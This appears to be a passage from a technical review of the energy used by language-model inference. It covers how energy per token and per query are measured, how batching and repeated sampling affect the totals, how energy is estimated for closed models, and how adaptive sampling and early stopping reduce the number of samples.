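A narrower method, closer to that of most earlier studies, gave 0.10 watt-hours, so the full figure is 2.4 times as high. Counting everything in the table instead of the chips alone multiplies the energy by about 1.7. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the narrower method also used data only from the most efficient tenth of data centres, to imitate a benchmark on a fully occupied machine.

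Google's full figure still leaves out training, users' own devices and the network outside the data centre. To find the energy of the "median prompt", the researchers ranked the models by their average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose the median because a few prompts with very long texts or on underused models use disproportionate energy. Long reasoning repeated many times would belong to that group, so the 0.24 watt-hours is a poor guide to its energy use. The paper doesn't give the number of tokens in the median prompt, so readers can't convert the result into energy per token.

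Other groups add different allowances to GPU energy. Elsworth and colleagues note that the AI Energy Score, a public ranking of models, suggests adding 30% for the rest of the server and then multiplying by 1.2 for the data centre, for a total of 1.56 times the GPU energy. MIT Technology Review doubled the GPU energy. In the most extreme case Elsworth and colleagues cite, two methods of measuring Llama 3.1 70B's energy use differed sixfold, from about 580 to 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 against 0.28 watt-hours per prompt. Batch size can explain part of a gap like this, because the AI Energy Score runs one request at a time.

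An allowance that multiplies every figure by the same number, such as the one for cooling, does not change the ratio between the energy of one sample and that of eight. It matters when comparing figures from different studies, because part of the difference may come from the allowance.

### Energy per token and energy per query

Energy per query is the measured energy divided by the number of questions asked. With repeated sampling, it includes all N samples and the step that combines them. Energy per token is the same energy divided by the number of tokens, but researchers disagree about which tokens to count. Samsi and colleagues (2023), who measured LLaMA models on two generations of Nvidia GPUs, counted only output tokens, while Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) counted both input and output tokens.

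The difference is greatest when prompts are long. Suppose ten samples of 500 tokens share a 2,000-token prompt and the batch uses 3,000 joules:

| Tokens counted | Number | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 5,000 | 0.60 J |
| Output, and the prompt once | 7,000 | 0.43 J |
| Output, and the prompt for every sample | 25,000 | 0.12 J |

All three figures describe the same electricity use, but the last looks five times as efficient as the first.

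Dividing energy by output tokens alone causes a different problem, because the energy usually still includes prefill. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured a 1-billion-parameter Llama model generating ten tokens for each of 16 requests. It used 0.39 joules per output token with 512-token prompts and 2.2 joules with 2,048-token prompts, 5.7 times as much. When input tokens are also counted, the same measurements come to 7.4 and 10.7 millijoules per token, an increase of only 1.4 times. Both measures are valid, but one study's output-token figure is not comparable with another's combined figure.

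Wilhelm and colleagues argue that energy per token should be a standard measure of a model alongside accuracy. It describes how efficiently a model runs on given hardware, regardless of answer length, and a user can multiply it by the token counts on a bill to estimate the energy used.

Chung, Liu and colleagues at ML.ENERGY report energy per complete answer rather than per token. They argue that part of an answer isn't a completed request, and that a per-token figure doesn't reflect how verbose a model is. In their tests, answers from Mistral Large were on average 36% longer than those from Mixtral 8×7B, so at the same energy per token Mistral Large would use 36% more energy per answer. The difference in length can be much larger between reasoning models. In Du and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated 26 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.4, so it would need to use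 1/26 as much energy per token to match GPT-5.4's energy per problem.

For repeated sampling, energy per query is a better measure than energy per token, as the ML.ENERGY researchers argue. Eight samples in one batch produce about eight times the text for perhaps 1.6 times the energy, so energy per token falls even though answering the question takes more electricity. Energy per token is still useful for comparing two ways of generating the same text, such as with and without prefix sharing. Neither measure accounts for whether the answer was right, which requires measuring energy per correct answer.

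### What causes the large differences

The broadest measurements so far come from the same group. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models on seven tasks in 1,858 configurations, using Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 GPUs. They measured only GPU energy and, for text, divided the steady-state energy by the number of generated tokens.

The type of task made the greatest difference among language models. Solving problems with reasoning switched on used 25 times as much energy per answer as ordinary conversation, at 4,625 joules against 184. Those averages come from different models, but Qwen 3 32B can do both kinds of task, and the gap was nearly as large:

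| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Conversation | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token at a batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token at the largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

Reasoning answers were 11 times as long, and each token took about twice as much energy because the larger KV cache allowed only smaller batches. Together, these differences account for the 23-fold gap. Drawing many long reasoning samples therefore uses more tokens and also saves less energy through batching.

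The other causes affect energy per token:

| What changed | Comparison | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Large batches against small ones | 3 to 5 times lower |
| Model design | A 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 that uses about 3 billion for each token, against an ordinary 32-billion one | 3.6 times lower |
| GPU | B200 against H100 at the same speed limits | Median 35% lower, from 82% lower to 53% higher |
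| Number format | 8-bit against 16-bit, batches of 8 to 16 | Median 30% higher |
| Number format | 8-bit against 16-bit, batches of 65 to 256 | Median 11% lower |

The effect of several of these causes on energy depends on the batch size. Storing numbers in 8 bits takes less memory and allows faster arithmetic, but converting them adds work, so it saves energy only when the GPU is busy. Adding a second GPU usually uses more energy at the same batch size, but it can also make a larger batch possible. In one test with the model GPT-OSS 120B, one GPU could hold only 64 sequences while two could hold 2,048, and the two used less energy in total.

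Researchers therefore have to report the batch size, along with the model and the GPU, to compare sampling methods fairly. A three- to fivefold difference between two published figures for energy per token may be due only to how full the servers were. Many of the study's comparisons use each model's most efficient configuration, so their figures are closer to those of a well-run service than to those of a researcher's half-used GPU.

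### Estimating energy for closed models

A researcher who knows the model and the chip can calculate energy without a power sensor. *TokenJoule* (2026) counts the arithmetic operations and the bytes moved, then multiplies each count by the energy used per operation or byte. On an A100, fetching one byte from the GPU's main memory takes about 105 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and one 16-bit matrix operation takes 0.7, so fetching a byte uses as much energy as about 150 operations. This is one reason memory-bound decode takes so much energy. In 151 test runs, the predicted counts of operations and bytes differed from the chips' counters by an average of 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100.

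That calculation doesn't work for GPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers don't disclose how large the models are or how they run them. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how its models compare in energy use. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating the energy use of closed models.

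The group measured more than 20 open models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs with different hardware and batch sizes. It then matched each closed model to the open models whose observed performance was most similar, and estimated its energy from their measured power curves. This gave a range for the energy per token, which the group checked against the few figures that companies have released.

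By these estimates, the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task by a factor of more than 30. The most capable versions, such as Claude Opus, used nearly four times as much energy as light ones such as Claude Haiku. Price was an imperfect guide to energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one in five comparisons.

The estimates can't show how a particular company runs its servers. If a provider uses larger batches, better chips or more efficient software than those used for the matched open models, its true energy use may fall outside the range. The group also found no meaningful link between a model's release date and its energy use, but this is weak evidence about the closed models because the method could miss efficiency gains that the open models don't share.

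Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* compares models at the same number of tokens, so it also leaves out the extra energy a model uses if it writes three times as much as another. Users can correct for this by multiplying the energy per token by their own token counts.

No such correction is possible for repeated sampling. Multiplying a fixed energy per token by the number of tokens gives eight samples of equal length eight times the energy of one, apart from any saving on the prompt. On a GPU with spare capacity the true factor may be closer to 1.6, but an outsider can't tell how busy the provider's servers are.

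Gemini needs a separate method because Google runs it on its own TPU chips, and no publicly available tool can measure their energy use directly. The Sustainable AI Group starts from the energy that Google reported for its AI chips and adjusts it using Gemini's observed performance, published TPU power figures and assumptions about the servers. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy of the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so Google's figure, which is from that month, could be far off for a model released in 2026.

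The dashboard counts the energy used by the chips, the rest of the server, idle capacity and cooling. By default, it assumes that a data centre uses 1.45 times the electricity of its computers, which is the US average, while Google reports 1.09 for its own data centres. That difference alone raises the energy estimate for the same computation by a third. Users can change the setting, and the group intends to replace its estimates whenever a provider publishes trustworthy measurements for a specific model.

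## How energy grows with the number of samples

In a study published in September 2026, Kashaniyan and Jannesari found that generating eight samples from Qwen2.5-1.5B used only 1.6 times the energy of generating one. They also tested a second small model, Phi-3-mini, and generated the eight samples in smaller groups, which shows how much of the saving comes from batching.

### From one sample to eight in a single batch

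The test used 100 GSM8K questions, and each job had one GPU to itself. Phi-3 ran on an older V100 and Qwen on an A100, so the two models' figures aren't comparable. The figures are averages of three runs and cover only the GPU, including its idle power.

| Samples | Phi-3, energy per question | Phi-3, extra energy per added sample | Qwen, energy per question | Qwen, extra energy per added sample |
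|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 631 J | – | 596 J | – |
| 2 | 795 J | 164 J | 670 J | 74 J |
| 4 | 974 J | 90 J | 802 J | 66 J |
| 8 | 1,286 J | 78 J | 975 J | 43 J |

For Phi-3, eight samples used 2.0 times the energy of one. The marginal energy, or extra energy per added sample, comes from the differences between rows. Phi-3's second sample added 164 joules, the third and fourth added about 90 each, and the fifth to eighth added about 78 each, an eighth of what the first sample used. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 49 joules per question, so Phi-3's drop from 90 to 78 could be chance. Qwen's drop from 66 to 43 joules is clearer.

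Energy per generated token fell over the same range, from 2.63 to 0.66 joules for Phi-3 and from 2.22 to 0.46 for Qwen. Vellaisamy and colleagues explain that a larger batch can lower this figure simply by spreading fixed energy use over more tokens.

On 500 questions, going from one sample to eight raised Phi-3's accuracy from 81.4% to 89.8% and Qwen's from 51.4% to 69.8%. Phi-3 used 164 joules to generate the second sample, but under the study's tie-breaking rule that sample can't affect the answer until a third one can break the tie.

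*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found the same kind of growth in a larger test on a newer GPU, Nvidia's B200. Going from one attempt at a problem to 50 multiplied the energy use of the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which write programs, by 6.9 to 18.6, depending on the model and test. On average, each of the 49 added attempts therefore used 12% to 36% as much energy as the first.

### Why later samples use less energy

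Energy is power multiplied by time, so an increase in either raises it. In Kashaniyan and Jannesari's test, going from one sample to eight raised Qwen's average power by 13%, from 113 to 128 watts, and its running time by 45%. For Phi-3, power rose by 16% and time by 76%. Most of the extra energy came from the GPU running longer.

The GPU ran longer mainly because a batch doesn't end until its longest sample does. A Qwen sample generated alone took about 20 milliseconds per token. At that speed, a batch of eight would take the measured 7.64 seconds if its longest sample had about 390 tokens. That length is plausible because, although the average was 270 tokens, 5% of Qwen's samples reached the 512-token limit.

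Separate measurements suggest that the steps themselves hardly slowed down. In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026), every sequence in a batch generated exactly 200 tokens on an A100. With short prompts, a batch of eight took about 4 to 12% longer than a single sequence.

The marginal energy falls because each new sample is less likely than the one before to be the longest so far. If the samples are independent, the Nth has a 1/N chance of being longer than all the earlier ones, which is 50% for the second and 12.5% for the eighth. When a sample isn't the longest, the GPU would run all of its steps anyway to generate a longer one, so the sample adds little energy beyond that of its own arithmetic and KV cache.

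### One call or eight

A generation schedule a×b calls the model a times in succession and draws b samples per call. Kashaniyan and Jannesari compared four schedules for eight samples, this time with both models on A100s. They also ran them on SciQ, which has very short answers, using V100s. The table gives each result relative to a single batch of eight, with Phi-3 first and Qwen second.

| Schedule | Energy, GSM8K | P95 latency, GSM8K | Energy, SciQ |
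|---|---|---|---|
| 1×8 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 2×4 | 1.63 / 1.66 | 1.81 / 1.97 | 1.29 / 1.38 |
| 4×2 | 2.71 / 2.86 | 3.21 / 3.57 | 1.75 / 2.04 |
| 8×1 | 4.64 / 4.86 | 5.77 / 6.12 | 2.57 / 3.34 |

On GSM8K, drawing the samples one after another used 4.6 to 4.9 times as much energy as a single batch and had about six times the P95 latency. For Qwen, the energy ratios calculated from the earlier table match the measured ones almost exactly. Two calls with four samples each should use 2 × 802 = 1,604 joules, or 1.65 times the 975 joules of one batch, and the measured ratio was 1.66. Eight single calls should use 4.89 times as much energy as one batch, and the measured ratio was 4.86. Splitting a batch uses more energy because each call repeats the energy use of a first sample.

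The GPU drew less power when it generated one sample at a time. With Phi-3, it averaged 140 watts, compared with 178 for the batch of eight. But each question took about 45 seconds instead of 7.5, so the energy per question rose from roughly 1,340 to 6,290 joules. A GPU uses much of its power just to stay on and ready, and a slower schedule draws that power for longer.

The result held up in several checks. The researchers reversed the order of the schedules in one of the three runs, in case the chip warming up gave the first schedule an advantage. They repeated the two extreme schedules on two more A100 machines per model, and the energy ratio stayed between 4.43 and 4.64 for Phi-3 and between 4.85 and 4.88 for Qwen. When they sorted the questions into four groups by answer length, the ratio was between 4.4 and 5.1 in every group, though each had only 25 questions.

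Splitting the batch increased energy use less on SciQ, but eight single calls still used 2.6 to 3.3 times the energy of one batch. Jin and colleagues instead found nearly proportional growth for one-token answers. Different hardware, software or prompts could each explain the difference. Kashaniyan and Jannesari don't attribute their smaller SciQ ratios to answer length, because the GPU differed too.

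Their rule for independent samples is to put as many in each call as memory allows. If only four of eight samples fit, two calls of four are best. They calculate that, for a million questions, generating Phi-3's samples one by one instead of together would use an extra 1.37 megawatt-hours and about 10,400 GPU-hours.

The exact ratios may not carry over to other set-ups, mainly because the GPU had no other work to do. Both models are also small, and their answers are far shorter than a reasoning model's. The software was Hugging Face's ordinary generation code, which is not built for serving many users. The experiment also can't separate the possible causes, which include repeated prompt processing, the overhead of starting each call, synchronisation and idle arithmetic units.

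### What changes on a busy server

Aun and colleagues use a simple model of a decode step to show how the cost of a token depends on the other requests on the server. Let W be the number of bytes of parameters that the GPU fetches at each step, K the size of one sequence's KV cache, and n the occupancy. The data that the GPU moves per generated token is then

W/n + K

Sequences that run together share the first term, W, but each adds the second, K, in full. The GPU moves T × (W + nK) bytes when n requests of T tokens each run together, compared with nT × (W + K) bytes when they run one after another.

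The modelled energy per output token falls by a factor of 22.5 when a workstation GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory runs 70 sequences at once, the most that fit, instead of one. This estimate is for Llama-3.1-8B with 2,048 tokens of context. Across 648 other combinations of memory, number format and similar settings, with contexts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the factor ranged from 10 to 48.

The 22.5-fold drop implies that one sequence's KV cache is about 3.2% of the size of the parameters. This is enough to compare the average cost of a token with the cost of an extra one, as a percentage of W:

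| Occupancy | Average per token | One more token, if there is room | Average relative to extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103% | 3.2% | 33 times |
| 8 | 16% | 3.2% | 5 times |
| 32 | 6.3% | 3.2% | 2 times |
| 70 | 4.6% | 3.2% | 1.5 times |

In this model, an extra sample on a nearly empty GPU adds almost no energy. At an occupancy of 70, the average energy per token has fallen most of the way to the energy an extra token adds, so an extra token uses only slightly less energy than the average one.

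Once the server is full, an extra sample no longer moves fewer bytes than the average sample. It can start only when another sequence finishes, and it takes a place that a waiting request would have had. If the sample is L tokens long, the server needs L/n more steps to finish all its work. Each step moves W + nK bytes, so the extra sample adds L × (W/n + K) bytes, which is exactly the average for a sample of that length.

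These figures measure data movement rather than joules, but Aun and colleagues also measured energy while replaying real traffic patterns. An estimate based on a constant 32 sequences was up to 70.5% below the GPU's actual energy use, so actual use was up to 3.4 times the estimate. Adjusting the estimate for the recorded occupancy kept the error within 9%. This check covered only a few short runs, and the adjustment was less accurate for a second model, gpt-oss-20b.

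That model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Different sequences often need different parameters, so the GPU fetches more of them as the batch grows. It fetched 4.1 gigabytes per step for one sequence and 13.2 for 64. According to the formula Aun and colleagues fitted, eight sequences need about 2.2 times as many bytes of parameters as one, whereas in an ordinary model the number is the same for both. Batching still saves energy on mixture-of-experts models, but each extra sample adds more energy than it would in an ordinary model.

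Measurements on a whole server show the same change, from samples that add little energy to samples that add about the average amount. *Where Does the Energy Go?* sent chat prompts to a server running vLLM at five different rates. The last column, calculated from the others, is the increase in power over the row above divided by the increase in tokens per second.

| Requests per second | Tokens per second | Power of the whole server | Average energy per token | Energy per extra token |
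|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 1,185 W | 2.96 J | – |
| 2 | 595 | 1,265 W | 2.13 J | 0.41 J |
| 4 | 1,158 | 1,327 W | 1.15 J | 0.11 J |
| 8 | 1,449 | 1,354 W | 0.94 J | 0.09 J |
| 16 | 1,494 | 1,375 W | 0.92 J | 0.47 J |

Between four and eight requests per second, an extra token used about a tenth of the average energy. Doubling the rate again to 16 raised the output by only 3%, so the server had apparently reached its limit. (The last figure in the table is rough, because it rests on a difference of 21 watts and 45 tokens per second.)

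An extra 500-token sample can use ten times as much energy depending on the traffic. It uses about 46 joules when the server receives between four and eight requests per second. At the server's limit, the sample occupies the whole server for a third of a second, which takes 460 joules or delays someone else's request by that long.

### When a GPU counts as busy

The batch size at which energy per token stops falling depends on the model and the GPU. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, energy per token for Qwen 3 Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model, levelled off at a batch of around 512 on one B200. For the much larger DeepSeek R1 on eight B200s, it was still falling at the largest batch that fit in memory. Eight samples would be a small addition to either batch, so energy per token depends mainly on how many requests from other users are already there.

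Results for speculative decoding also indicate when the GPU's spare capacity runs out. In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025), speculative decoding reduced energy use by up to 29% at batch sizes of 16 or fewer. At a batch size of 128, when the GPU had little idle capacity left, it used 26% more energy than ordinary decoding.

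Fernandez and colleagues also compared a plain PyTorch program with vLLM for large offline jobs. They estimated energy use from the prompt and answer lengths in records of real requests, and ran the largest batches that fit. vLLM used 73% less energy on short chats and 72% less on longer conversations, but only 38% less on code completion. The code requests had prompts of about 2,500 tokens and answers of 23, so much of their energy probably went into prefill, which gains less from batching. Continuous batching alone saved energy only at larger batches, because the scheduling overhead outweighed the benefit at small ones.

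Batching different requests can use extra energy on padding, which repeated sampling avoids because every sample for a question has the same prompt. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 with software that pads every prompt to the length of the longest in the batch. The GPU then processes the padding as well as the text. Energy per real prompt token was lowest at a batch size of two and nearly 25% higher at 16.

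The same study reports that the timing of requests can cut energy per request by a factor of 100, but this figure is doubtful. The researchers sent 10,000 requests to a serving program, one every half second, and report 0.0011 watt-hours (4 joules) per request. They also state that the GPU draws about 120 watts when idle, which is 60 joules every half second, so the reported figure can't include all of the GPU's energy. Their comparison using random arrival times is more believable. The serving program used 35 joules per request, compared with 432 for ordinary software that handled requests one at a time, a 12.5-fold reduction.

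### Marginal and attributed energy

The marginal energy of a sample is the extra energy the machine uses to draw it, which matters when deciding whether to draw another. It differs from attributed energy, which is a request's fair share of the measured total. The attributed shares add up to the total, so they can be used to bill customers or report emissions.

The marginal energies of requests generated together don't add up to the total. Suppose two users each ask for four samples from Phi-3 and the GPU generates all eight together, using as much energy as in Kashaniyan and Jannesari's test. Four samples use 974 joules and eight use 1,286, so either user could correctly claim to have added only 312 joules. The two claims add up to 624 joules, less than half of the total.

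The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared total, splits a batch's energy by averaging what each request adds over every order in which the requests could have joined. In a batch of two, the request that joins first adds 974 joules and the second adds 312. Each request's share is the average of the two, 643 joules, and the shares add up to the batch's total of 1,286 joules.

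Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JouleShare*, measured these shares on a real serving program. They ran all 255 subsets of each group of eight different requests on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and subtracted the GPU's idle power. On average, the eight requests used 1,989 joules together and 8,532 one at a time. When the requests arrived half a second apart under continuous batching, the saving was slightly smaller, with 2,545 joules used together and 8,286 one at a time.

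Luo and colleagues then compared the Shapley shares with a simpler rule that divides the energy in proportion to each request's prompt and output tokens. The simpler rule assigned about a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests. In the worst group, it assigned 2,528 joules to a request with an 8,254-token prompt, whose Shapley share was 975 joules. Requests with short prompts and 512 generated tokens received too small a share. Samples from a reasoning model also have short prompts and long outputs, so dividing a mixed batch's energy by total tokens would make repeated sampling look more efficient than it is.

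The exact measurements stop at groups of eight requests, because the number of subsets doubles with each added request. In an estimate for groups of 16, the errors were about the same size. All the tests replayed prepared groups instead of using live traffic.

The Shapley value needs no experiment for samples of the same question, because none differs from the others in advance and each has the same expected share. For eight Phi-3 samples, an equal split gives 161 joules each, about twice the marginal energy of the last four. The steady-state formula that Chung and colleagues use in the ML.ENERGY benchmark also gives attributed energy, so it overstates the energy one user would save by skipping a sample on a quiet server.

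Marginal energy can be an underestimate when many users draw extra samples. A single user who draws eight samples on a half-empty server adds very little energy use. If all users do the same, the server fills up and the operator has to switch on another, so the extra samples also account for the second server's idle power. For a service-wide decision, such as making eight samples the default, the average energy on a well-filled server is a better estimate.

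### Longer contexts leave less to share

Batching saves less energy as the context grows, because K in the formula grows with it. Chkir and colleagues measured this for four models, in the decode stage only. The table shows the energy used by eight sequences run together relative to one sequence run alone, calculated from their figures for energy per token.

| Model | 128 tokens of context | 512 | 1,024 | 1,800 |
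|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

On Phi-3, generating seven additional sequences raised total energy use by 21% with a short prompt and by 171% with 1,800 tokens of context. For a single sequence, energy per token rose by only about 10% over the same range. A test with one sample at a time would therefore miss most of the effect of context length.

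The difference between the models comes largely from the size of their caches. Transformer models compare tokens in several parallel units called attention heads. Phi-3 Mini and OPT store separate keys and values for every head, while Gemma and Mistral share them among groups of heads, which makes the cache smaller. Two models that use the same energy to generate one sample can therefore differ by a factor of two when generating eight samples.

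Longer contexts can also raise a GPU's power draw until it levels off. *The Cost of Context* (2026) found that an A100's power levelled off at about 280 to 310 watts once the context exceeded 16,384 tokens, after which additional energy use came from longer running times. With vLLM, the time per token stayed nearly constant up to about 32,000 tokens, so the length at which context starts to add substantial time and energy depends on the software as well as the chip.

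*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that as the shorter samples finish, the last tokens can come from a small batch while the GPU still draws high power. On a private GPU, a 32-sample vote may end with one long sample running alone, whose remaining tokens each use as much energy as they would without batching.

Aun and colleagues' formula gives an idea of how much of the saving from batching remains for reasoning models. The GPU in their example has room for about 143,000 tokens of KV cache, or 70 sequences of 2,048 tokens. A full batch of these moves 22.5 times less data per token than a single sequence. At 8,192 tokens each, only 17 sequences fit and the factor falls to about 6. At 20,000 tokens, seven fit and the factor is 2.9. A GPU with more memory would hold more sequences, but it would still have to read each sequence's cache at every step,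 and at 20,000 tokens that cache is almost a third of the size of the model's parameters.

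## Stopping early: what adaptive sampling saves, and in which unit

Drawing the same number of samples for every question is wasteful. If the first four of 32 samples agree, the other 28 will probably only confirm the result. Adaptive sampling means deciding along the way whether to draw another sample. Most researchers report the savings as samples or tokens not generated. But checking after every sample prevents the samples from being generated together, so the user may wait longer and the GPU may use more electricity.

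### Stopping when the vote is settled

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues introduced Adaptive-Consistency in *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023). After each sample, the method counts the votes for the two leading answers and calculates the probability that the model is more likely to give the leader than the runner-up. If that probability is above a threshold, it returns the leader. Otherwise it draws another sample, up to a fixed maximum.

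If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the probability equals the chance that n₁ + n₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most n₁ heads. The default threshold is 95%, according to Park and colleagues. Four unanimous samples are enough, since they give a probability of 31/32, or 96.9%. If the runner-up has one vote, the leader needs six, so the software stops after seven samples at the earliest. If the runner-up has two votes, the leader needs eight. In the original experiments, the method used up to 7.9 times fewer samples than voting with a fixed N.

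*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) describes a simpler version, which stops sampling once the leading answer's share of the votes passes a threshold. That rule needs a minimum number of samples, because after the first sample the leading answer always has 100% of the votes.

Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which Li, Yuan and colleagues proposed in *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024), draws samples in small groups and stops when all the answers in a group agree. It therefore checks less often than a method that checks after every sample. If the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, a group of five is unanimous about 59% of the time. The samples within a group can run in parallel, which affects energy use.

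Close votes limit what any such rule can save. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* gives the number of samples that a rule needs, on average, to identify the most frequent answer when the two leading answers have nearly equal probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the allowed error δ is small:

samples ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/δ)

If the two answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and the allowed error is 5%, that is about 420 samples. Halving the difference between the probabilities roughly quadruples the number.

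The same paper proposes ASC-D, a method that gets more information from each sample. After a model has written out its reasoning, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B gave the four options of a science question 26%, 43%, 21% and 10%. Ordinary voting uses only the one answer drawn from those probabilities, while ASC-D uses all four and stops sampling when there is enough evidence for one answer. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Redux, it needed 46.4% to 95.6% fewer samples than rules that use only the drawn answers, with the largest savings on the closest votes.

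The gain depends on how undecided the model is at the end of its reasoning. If every sample ends with a probability of nearly 100% on one option, the probabilities contain no more information than the vote. This may often happen with models that reason at length, whereas the test used three small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The method also needs a known list of answers and access to the probabilities, which some paid interfaces don't provide.

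Other rules also use the model's confidence. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) weights each vote by confidence. Across three models and two mathematics benchmarks, this took 18% to 41% less computation than counting votes, and accuracy changed by less than one point. *Task-and-Model-Aware Fractal-Consistency for Efficient LLM Reasoning* checks the parts of an answer separately, so it can combine samples that are each only partly right. It reports up to 55% lower sampling cost.

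A narrow vote is a good sign that an answer may still change. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) took 16 samples for each of about a thousand questions, then 16 more for the 201 questions on which the leading answer was ahead by six votes or fewer. The winner changed on 33 of those 201 questions, and in 29 of the 33 cases the lead had been at most two votes. Continuing to sample in blocks of 32 until the lead reached 12 votes, with a limit of 512 samples, raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.3%.

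*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can also take a wide lead when the model is confidently mistaken. Stopping early loses no accuracy on those questions, because further votes would only have made the wrong answer more certain.

### Dividing a budget among questions

Someone with thousands of questions may have a fixed budget of samples to divide among them. Feng and colleagues first work out the ideal division for a user who already knows each question's margin m, the quantity that determines how fast its vote settles. The best number of samples is

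x = (1/m) × ln(m/λ) if m is at least λ, and 0 otherwise

where λ is a cut-off that depends on the budget. With λ = 0.01, a question with a margin of 0.4 gets 9 samples, one with 0.1 gets 23 and one with 0.027 gets 37. At 0.012 the number falls back to 15, and below 0.01 it is zero. The hardest questions get nothing because a sample there improves the expected result less than a sample elsewhere. (In practice every question needs at least one sample, a condition that the formula ignores.)

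Under the paper's assumptions about how margins are distributed, halving the remaining error then takes twice as many samples, rather than four times as many with an equal division.

Users don't know the margins in practice, so Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, estimates them as it samples. It uses two measures of confidence, one from Adaptive-Consistency and the other, PPR-1v1, from statistical research on finding the most common outcome. PPR-1v1 is stricter because its guarantee still holds when the software checks the vote after every sample. For a four-option question and an allowed error of 5%, it requires ten unanimous samples, compared with four for Adaptive-Consistency.

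Before each new sample, Blend-ASC ranks all the questions twice, once by each measure, with the least certain first. If t of the T samples in the budget have gone, it gives the next sample to the question with the lowest value of

(1 − t/T) × rank by Adaptive-Consistency + (t/T) × rank by PPR-1v1

The choice follows Adaptive-Consistency early in the run and PPR-1v1 towards the end, because the first works better with few samples and the second with many. On average, the method needed 6.8 times fewer samples than dividing the budget equally. It has no threshold to tune, and it stops exactly when the budget runs out. Feng and colleagues note that the earlier rules can't reliably stop at that point.

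Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *PETS*, treat the same problem as crowdsourcing, in which an organiser pays many unreliable workers to label items and must decide which items need more labels. Each sample corresponds to one worker's label. The goal is to return the answer that an unlimited vote would give, which they approximate with 64 samples.

PETS has an offline version for users who have all their questions at the start. It repeatedly gives the next sample to the question whose result it could improve most. The online version handles questions as they arrive:

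1. Beforehand, it sorts a set of training questions into difficulty groups and estimates how quickly the vote settles in each.
2. It divides the budget among the groups by repeatedly giving two more samples to the group that would gain most. It adds two at a time because an even vote is no more accurate than the odd vote before it.
3. When a question arrives, it draws four samples. The pattern of answers (all four alike, three against one, and so on) determines the group.
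4. It draws the rest of that group's allowance and takes the vote.

On GPQA's science questions, the offline version matched the 64-sample vote for Qwen3-4B with 2,780 samples in total, 75% fewer than the 11,013 needed with an equal division. The online version used 30% to 55% fewer samples, depending on the model. It did worse on small sets of contest problems, where it needed more samples than an equal division in five of 20 comparisons.

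The offline calculation took 212 seconds for the GPQA questions, compared with about five for the online one. All these results are in samples, which the researchers took from a stored collection of 128 per question. They didn't measure how long it would take to generate the samples in the method's order.

### Cutting off samples in progress

Stopping rules of this kind let every sample run to its end. With reasoning models this can waste many tokens, since the longest samples often never reach an answer. Park and colleagues' method, Funnel of Thoughts, starts 32 samples together and stops some of them before they finish.

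It relies on words such as "wait", "actually" and "perhaps", which become more common when a model's reasoning is going in circles. In their collection of 115,200 samples, wrong ones contained 6.1 of these hesitation markers per 1,000 characters and correct ones 3.5. Accuracy was 96.9% in the tenth of samples with the fewest markers and 65.6% in the tenth with the most. The algorithm pauses when the samples reach 6,000, 10,000 and 14,000 tokens, and each time it does the following:

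1. It looks for samples that already contain a final answer. It saves those answers as votes and stops generating the samples.
2. It counts the 21 hesitation markers in each remaining sample and divides by the length of the text.
3. It keeps the 67% of remaining samples with the lowest density, rounded down but never fewer than two, and deletes the others.

After the last pause, the surviving samples run to the end, and the most common answer among all saved and finished samples wins.

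Suppose 15 of the 32 samples have finished by 6,000 tokens. The algorithm keeps 11 of the other 17. If three more finish by 10,000 tokens, it keeps five of the remaining eight. If another finishes by 14,000, it keeps two of the last four. If both finish, the vote has 15 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 21 answers. In the experiments, an average of 3.1 samples were still running at the last pause and 19.7 were counted in the vote.

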